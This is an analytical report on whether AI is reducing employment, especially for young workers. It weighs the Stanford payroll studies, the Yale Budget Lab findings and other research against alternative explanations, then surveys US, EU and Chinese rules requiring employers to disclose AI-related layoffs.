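The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each group by age. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed, while nursing aides are among the less exposed.

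The latest version of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data to June 2026. It reports that since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the three least exposed groups. If it had grown as fast in the most exposed occupations, they would have about 110 workers of that age for every 100 in November 2022, instead of 89. That gap is about 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

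Of the 21-point gap between the more and less exposed occupations, 11 points are an actual fall in employment in the more exposed group, and the other ten are growth that did not happen there. Headlines that describe the 19% as a fall in young people's employment are therefore wrong.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers do not see widespread displacement across the economy. Among young workers, the change seems to come mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

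Employment in exposed occupations could have fallen simply because the companies employing many such workers were doing badly. To test this, the researchers compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month. If a software company loses a big client and shrinks every team by 10%, both groups shrink at the same rate, so the cut doesn't affect the comparison. In the 2025 paper, the difference between the two groups was about 16%.

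The method cannot account for a shock that affects only some jobs within a firm. A company that cancels a new product may stop hiring junior programmers but still need receptionists, and its records would look the same as if AI had taken over the programming.

The researchers used records of people's requests to Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. The 2026 version adds that employment fell for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that rely on practice. Neither finding proves that AI is the cause, but high interest rates alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

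Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list several weaknesses:

- The gap shrinks when they account for education.
- Some of the differences began before people widely used generative AI.
- The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.
- After improvements to the data, the within-firm estimates still point the same way but depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

These problems make the exact figure of 19% less reliable than the direction of the change. ADP's payroll customers are also not a random sample of employers, although the company serves about one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates the main results monthly.

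The study is not mainly about technology companies, and the gap remains after the researchers exclude those companies and all computer occupations. The study also doesn't fit the largest layoffs of 2026 very well, because managers made up about 30% of the people on Meta's layoff notices, and few managers are under 26.

### Fewer young people at technology companies

The change is even sharper at technology companies. ABC 17 News published an analysis of more than 120,000 employees at large public technology companies, in which the share of workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025. The article presents this as confirmation that AI affects entry-level workers first.

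Most of the fall could have happened without any young employees losing their jobs. Over those 30 months, about half of the people who were 21 to 25 at the start turned 26 or older. If the companies had hired nobody that young and dismissed nobody, aging alone would have reduced the group's share from 15% to about 7.5%. The figures are strong evidence that these companies nearly stopped hiring graduates, but they don't show why, since a company that had hired too many people in 2021 would do the same.

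Entry-level hiring for technology jobs has also fallen sharply in New York City in recent years, according to the Center for an Urban Future's *Strengthening NYC’s Entry-Level Tech Pathways in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Why the Yale Budget Lab finds little change

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looks at the whole labour market instead of one age group. The think tank Brookings says its researchers and the Budget Lab measured how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should fall.

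The researchers measured change in the occupational mix as the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. For example, if programmers fall from five to four of every 100 workers over a few years and nurses rise from ten to 11, the mix has changed by 1%. The researchers compared the speed of this change with how fast the mix changed when computers and the internet spread.

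Yale's Budget Lab found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady, and that exposure was not rising among the unemployed, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* In early 2026 the lab still described a labour market of "stability, not major disruption", according to Fortune (2026). Its June update again found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that occupations had changed slightly faster than in the early months of previous technologies.

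The main objection to this method is that it is too coarse to detect the effect the Stanford researchers describe. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them equals less than 0.4% of the workforce, which ordinary changes in the occupational mix would easily hide. The method also cannot detect when a company keeps the same occupations but hires fewer people in all of them.

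The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Even the Stanford researchers now say in their title that there is no widespread displacement. The Yale results are strong evidence against claims that AI has already removed a large share of office jobs, but almost no evidence against the claim that it has made those jobs harder to get into.

### New evidence on graduates and wages

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether AI began to raise recent graduates' unemployment in 2026. They used June, July and August data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and young workers without a degree. If employers had stopped recruiting in general, all three groups should have done worse, but if AI had replaced entry-level office work, recent graduates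 should have fallen behind the other two.

Unemployment among recent graduates showed no statistically significant increase over earlier summers, either on its own or relative to either comparison group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

*Graduating into Disruption*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

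The results may differ because the researchers studied different groups. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed degrees, a five-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, while the lower pay shows up in the Census paper. But computer science graduates would have struggled after the pandemic hiring boom even without AI, so the 13% does not measure AI's effect alone.

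In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6.7% relative to the others after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure using records of what people do with Claude. They conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

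This conclusion is hard to apply to technology workers. The effect was concentrated among low earners. Top earners, who include many programmers, showed no significant change. Low-paid workers also received unusually large raises after the pandemic, so their wage growth might have slowed after 2023 anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed occupations. Edlich and Slok also used averages for whole occupations, so growth among older workers could hide a fall in junior hiring.

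### What else could explain the pattern?

AI models became widely available just as several other things were changing, so a fall in hiring after 2022 is weak evidence by itself that AI was the cause. AI and the other changes would be expected to reduce different jobs at different times.

| Explanation | Jobs that should shrink | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jobs with tasks AI can automate, in any industry | From 2023 at the earliest, growing as AI improves |
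| Interest rates | Jobs that depend on borrowing and new investment | From 2022, easing as rates fall |
| End of the pandemic boom | Jobs that grew unusually fast in 2020–2022 | From 2022, stopping near the earlier level |
| Tax on software development | US software jobs, especially at firms with little spare cash | From 2022, easing after July 2025 |
| Work moved abroad | Jobs that people can do remotely, at any age | Gradual, with matching growth abroad |

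The timing gives some support to the explanation that interest rates caused the decline. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, dispute the Stanford study's interpretation. They found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but according to a Brookings review of the research, the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT could not have started it. Google sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates are strong evidence against attributing the whole decline to AI.

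In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly accept the point. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They think other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall.

The researchers found less evidence that interest rates caused what came later. Occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When the researchers split occupations into groups with above-average and below-average sensitivity, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both groups. The interest rate data cover broad occupational groups and do not separate workers by age, so young programmers at start-ups could be more sensitive to rates than the figures suggest.

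The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, but this is limited evidence against this explanation because borrowing had not become cheap again. In December 2026, economists still expected a rate rise, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

The end of the pandemic hiring boom better explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, and those at companies such as Amazon that had grown unusually fast, than the later decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. If companies were only removing surplus staff, employment should have returned to its earlier path and then stabilised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 these workers had already lost the relative advantage they gained during the pandemic. The later decline took them below the old level. The end of the boom also doesn't explain why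 the gap persists outside the technology industry.

From 2022, US companies had to deduct software development costs over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad, instead of all at once. For example, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers in the US made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It therefore owed 21% corporate tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000. Large, profitable companies could absorb the delay more easily.

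In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. The Stanford gap still widened from 15% to 19% over the following year, and there were large technology layoffs in 2026. If the earlier tax rule had been the main cause, hiring of young programmers should have begun to recover. The rule also could not explain the fall in employment among young customer service representatives, though it probably added to the pressure on start-ups from 2022 to 2024.

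**Work moved abroad.** American companies have been expanding in India, where skilled staff cost much less, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was linked to whether their occupation allowed remote work. Remote jobs are easier to move abroad, but employers may also be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet.

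But the gap in the Stanford study remains when the researchers exclude occupations that suit remote work. Moving programming abroad should also affect experienced programmers, whose employment has held up. Oracle cut 12% of its staff outside the United States, and India's five largest IT companies were growing slowly. The Indian companies' figures leave out the engineering centres that foreign companies run in India, so relocation could still matter at some employers.

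Interest rates and the end of the boom probably explain much of what happened in 2022 and 2023. They explain the continued decline in entry-level hiring since 2024 less well, and AI's share of that decline has probably grown. The evidence is too indirect to quantify that share.

### What employers expect

The surveys from India and Israel found that AI had affected hiring at more companies than it had affected layoffs. In a survey of American human resources leaders covered in *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles* (Hale, 2026), 94% expected AI to create new entry-level jobs within five years, mostly in managing and supervising AI.

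That figure doesn't mean they expect more entry-level jobs overall. If a company stops hiring 60 junior analysts a year and starts hiring 20 people to supervise AI agents, its head of human resources can truthfully say AI has created new roles. The survey answers are also forecasts, while the fall in entry-level postings has already happened.

Companies' expectations of AI may themselves cause job losses. Lisa Simon, the chief economist at Revelio Labs, told Nickelsburg that companies were "betting" on AI tools making people much more productive, and were leaving posts unfilled or cutting staff before the gains had fully appeared. She also said it was hard to tell from the data whether AI was driving the layoffs. If she is right about the bet, employment could fall because of AI even where the tools disappoint, and companies would later have to hire again.

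### Finding another job

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. The whole difference came from people taking longer to find new jobs, not from workers losing or leaving their jobs at a faster pace.

Unemployment can rise without more layoffs if people take longer to find work. If 1% of workers become unemployed each month and 25% of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at about 3.8% and the average search lasts four months. If only 20% find work each month, the rate rises to about 4.8% and the average search to five months. Employers would have to dismiss a quarter more people each month to raise unemployment that much through job losses alone.

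Eckhardt and Goldschlag reached a different result in 2025, finding that unemployment had risen less in occupations with higher AI exposure, according to Brookings. They used the Current Population Survey, which has too few respondents for detailed comparisons of narrow age groups. Kaymak's study also covers a later period, when AI tools were better and more companies used them, but it is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains.

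Kaymak's results cover whole occupations, not just people laid off by technology companies. Former Oracle or Meta employees may do better because they have a well-known employer on their CV. But many of them started looking for work at the same time and often in the same places. More than 11,000 technology workers in Washington state lost their jobs in the year to April 2026, and unemployment in the Seattle area rose above 5%, according to KUOW.

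Simon considers the slowdown in hiring a bigger change for technology workers than the layoffs. In May she said the hiring rate had been falling every month. Amazon still had more openings than any other company in Washington, but Microsoft's openings had dropped 46% in a month.

Employers across the country had 214,000 more job openings in October than in September, and the increase was strongest in fields that seem vulnerable to AI. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. But Irwin notes that the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, so the extra openings had not yet led to more hiring. Fewer employees were also resigning, which usually means that they are less confident of finding a better job.

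Unemployment insurance records could provide a more direct measure of what happens after a layoff. In June 2026, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues began using California's claims to track job losses related to AI (*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, 2026). Claims come from people who have lost work, so they exclude announced cuts that never happen. But a programmer who quickly takes a job at half the salary may never file a claim, and would count as re-employed in most other statistics.

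## What employers must tell workers and governments

The most direct way to learn how many layoffs AI causes would be to ask employers. U.S. federal law requires large employers to announce big layoffs in advance, but not to give a reason. New York and Connecticut have begun asking about automation, California has passed a law to do so, and a bill in Congress would require regular reports from large employers nationwide.

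### The WARN Act and its gaps

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act took effect in February 1989 and applies to most employers with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers and recent hires. Employers must give 60 days' notice to the affected workers or their union, and to the state and local governments, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's fact sheet *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*.

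The WARN Act applies to a layoff of at least 500 people at one site within 30 days, according to Legal Aid at Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act*. It also applies to a layoff of 50 if that removes a third of the site's workforce or if the whole site closes. Smaller cuts within 90 days count together unless the employer can show they had separate causes, according to AcqNotes' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)*.

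These thresholds leave out many technology layoffs. Suppose a software company has ten offices in Texas with 1,200 employees each and lays off 300 people at every one. Each cut is below 500 and affects only a quarter of the site's workers, so the company could dismiss 3,000 people without a federal notice. Buyouts, attrition and jobs abroad don't count. At sites with at least 75 employees, California's stricter law covers any layoff of 50 or more people within 30 days, whatever their share of the workforce.

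An employer that fails to give notice may owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs* says the department cannot pursue the money for workers, so they have to go to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* says employers may be exempt when the cause of the layoffs was unforeseeable.

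This penalty is roughly what the company would have paid to keep people on the payroll for the notice period. A company that wants to cut off employees' access to its systems the same morning can therefore pay them for 60 days instead of giving notice. It can also offer severance in return for a signed agreement. Keller Rohrback's *The WARN Act* warns that such an agreement may include a release of WARN claims. Meta's average severance in May was far more than most of its employees could have won in court for not receiving notice.

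The notices that employers do file often include job titles, which made it possible to see what kinds of jobs Amazon and Meta had cut. But each state publishes them separately, and Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* names six states that publish no usable list or keep the notices confidential. A private database that combines the rest has notices covering 5.3 million workers since 1987, about as many people as American employers lay off or discharge every three months.

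### No yes answers in New York

In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

By early 2026, New York had received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None had ticked the box to report replacing workers with AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found that this was still true in May. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) repeated the finding in December but gave no newer count.

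If each of those 162 employers had a 2% chance of AI contributing to its layoffs, and all answered truthfully, there would be only about a 4% chance that none answered yes. So either AI contributed to layoffs at very few of them, or some did not report it.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. In a New York Fed survey of firms in the region, very few reported layoffs because of AI, although some were hiring less. Firms have less reason to hide the truth in a survey than in a public notice. The count from early 2026 also came before the spring surge in layoffs that companies attributed to AI.

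Amazon's answer makes the second explanation plausible too. WIRED's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* reported that Amazon gave "economic" as its reason, a term broad enough to be true of almost any layoff. Yet Amazon had stressed AI when it announced the October 2025 cuts, and its chief executive had played down financial reasons.

The form itself also makes it easy for employers to answer no. National Law Review notes that New York added the automation question without changing its WARN law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. The state has not clarified what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause of a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will mean little without clear guidance.

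### New laws and bills

Other legislators have tried to write a more precise question. The table compares the main versions.

| Measure | Status | What employers file | AI's required part in the job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | In use since March 2025 | A tick on each layoff notice | Technology "contributed" |
| Connecticut's AI law | In force since October 2026 | A statement to the state with each layoff notice | Layoffs "related to" AI "or another technological change" |
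| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026 | Extra details in layoff notices | AI or other automation caused them "in whole or in substantial part" |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed, but unsigned in late August 2026 | A yearly report to the state | Due "in full or in part" to AI |
| Warner–Hawley bill | Before Congress | A quarterly report to the US Department of Labor | "Substantially due to" AI |

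Connecticut asks employers the broadest question. Under the wording quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026), a company that replaces an old payroll system would have to give the same answer as one that replaces its programmers with AI agents.

California requires much more detail. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) requires employers to report the number, occupation and location of the jobs lost to automation, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of technology. The notice must also carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state will publish summaries every quarter. Giella says the law starts in July 2027, but the text sets no start date, and most California laws without one take effect on 1 January.

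The original bill went much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), legislators dropped a 90-day notice period, a right for displaced workers to bid first for other jobs at the company, and a duty to report when AI led an employer to stop hiring for an occupation. The state will instead study AI's effect on hiring and report by January 2028. Dropping the reporting duty matters most for measuring AI's effect, because surveys and payroll data suggest that AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs.

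New York's AI Labor Information Act would require annual reports from businesses with more than 50 employees and from all publicly traded companies operating in the state. Every March, they would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how many vacated posts they had decided not to refill. The bill, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would give companies that fail to report 90 days to comply before fining them up to $500 a day. Its sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it on 27 August, and Giella's December overview does not list it among the state laws in force.

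New York legislators also introduced a bill that would give displaced workers a 90-day transition, with either continued pay or retraining. National Law Review reports that wilful violations could cost an employer up to $10,000 a day. Another bill would require employers to estimate the share of affected positions. It went to a Senate committee in January, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in November 2025. Warner's office (2025) says that major companies and federal agencies would have to report, and that the Department of Labor would publish the results. Congress.wiki's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* says employers would count layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and people in retraining. It warns that firms could interpret "substantially due to AI" differently. Members of both parties introduced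 a House version in June 2026.

### Europe: consultation before dismissal

European Union law requires employers to notify and consult workers' representatives before a large layoff. The 1998 directive on collective redundancies usually applies to 30 or more dismissals within 30 days at a site with at least 300 employees, with lower thresholds for smaller sites. The employer must give the representatives its reasons in writing and consult them on how to avoid or reduce the dismissals, with the aim of reaching an agreement. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notice. Member states add their own rules on notice periods, severance and acceptable reasons.

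In June 2026, Oracle laid off 526 people in Romania, an EU member, almost certainly enough for the directive to apply. They had two months' notice on full pay, whereas the people Oracle dismissed in September found out on their last working day.

If Oracle drew up its list of names in the spring, as a former employee said, it may have decided whom to lay off before consultation could change the decision. Oracle could not excuse this by saying that its American headquarters made the decision, because the directive imposes the same duties on a subsidiary when its parent decides. The union confederation BNS complained about collective bargaining, which is a separate obligation, so its complaint does not establish that Oracle broke the consultation rules.

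The directive also covers some departures that WARN does not. If an employer dismisses at least five people, departures that it initiated and workers agreed to also count towards the threshold. Endava's plan for about 300 people in Romania to leave, many perhaps by agreement, could therefore require consultation. An American company could arrange the same number of buyouts without filing a notice.

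French law treats technological change as one of the economic grounds for dismissal, as Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* explains. The employer must first try to retrain the worker or find them another post. A French employer that has automated a job therefore has a reason to say so, which an American employer lacks.

### China: adopting AI is the employer's choice

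Chinese courts have taken nearly the opposite view in disputes over individual dismissals. Le Recul reports that a court in Hangzhou awarded 260,000 yuan (roughly $37,000) to an employee dismissed after AI took over his work. Decisions in Guangzhou and Beijing also favoured workers.

Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with notice or an extra month's pay, if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. A flood or a government order to relocate might qualify. The courts reasoned that a company chooses to adopt AI, so it should bear the risk and cannot treat the result as a change in objective circumstances.

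China's Labour Contract Law allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if the employer has first tried to change the employees' contracts. The employer must also consult the union or staff 30 days in advance and report its plan to the authorities. Le Recul's headline, which says it is illegal in China to dismiss a worker replaced by AI, is therefore too broad. An employer can also avoid a court case by not replacing people who resign.

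The rulings have not reassured everyone. Pak (2026) notes in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that China's top leaders are pushing companies to adopt AI while the economy is sluggish. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that calls for a comprehensive law on AI are growing.

### Would disclosure reveal the cause?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that governments cannot prepare for job losses without data on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) found that policymakers lacked reliable data on when, where and how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the sponsors say that yearly figures by industry and region would show where to fund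 retraining. This is a good argument for collecting the same information every year, even if the first figures are rough.

The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* objects that companies cannot separate AI's effect from ordinary restructuring and market conditions. It also raises the concern that reports would expose trade secrets and that federal law would soon override the state's. The last objection is weak as long as the federal bill has not passed. New York would publish only aggregate figures, which reduces the risk to trade secrets, though figures for a sector with one dominant company might still reveal information about that company.

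The objection that layoffs can have mixed causes is stronger. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 people. A chatbot has taken over the work of 200 of them, the pay of another 500 will go towards data centres, and the company hired the other 300 in 2021 and no longer needs them. The company would tick one box on New York's WARN form, without showing how many of the jobs AI affected. In California it would report 200, because that law covers only technology that replaces or automates positions. In New York's proposed yearly report it could justify either 200 or 700, depending on whether building data centres counts as "use" of AI.

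Companies can make some of these estimates when they want to, as Salesforce did for its support department. Companies that can tell investors how much AI saves them can also give a state a rough number, but only if the form specifies what to count.

California's version comes closest to showing whether AI replaced workers, because it covers the tasks AI will take over as well as the cause of the layoffs. If an employer reports that AI will handle its customer emails, then six months later advertises for people to answer them, outsiders can see that something went wrong. None of the forms would reliably show whether a company cut jobs to pay for AI, and its accounts are a better guide.

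An employer that doesn't want to put "technology displacement" at the top of a dismissal letter can still call the cut a reorganisation and leave out the details. Official notices will therefore tend to understate AI's part in layoffs, while counts based on public announcements, such as Challenger's, may overstate it. California's quarterly totals will be more useful as a minimum count of AI-related layoffs than as an estimate.
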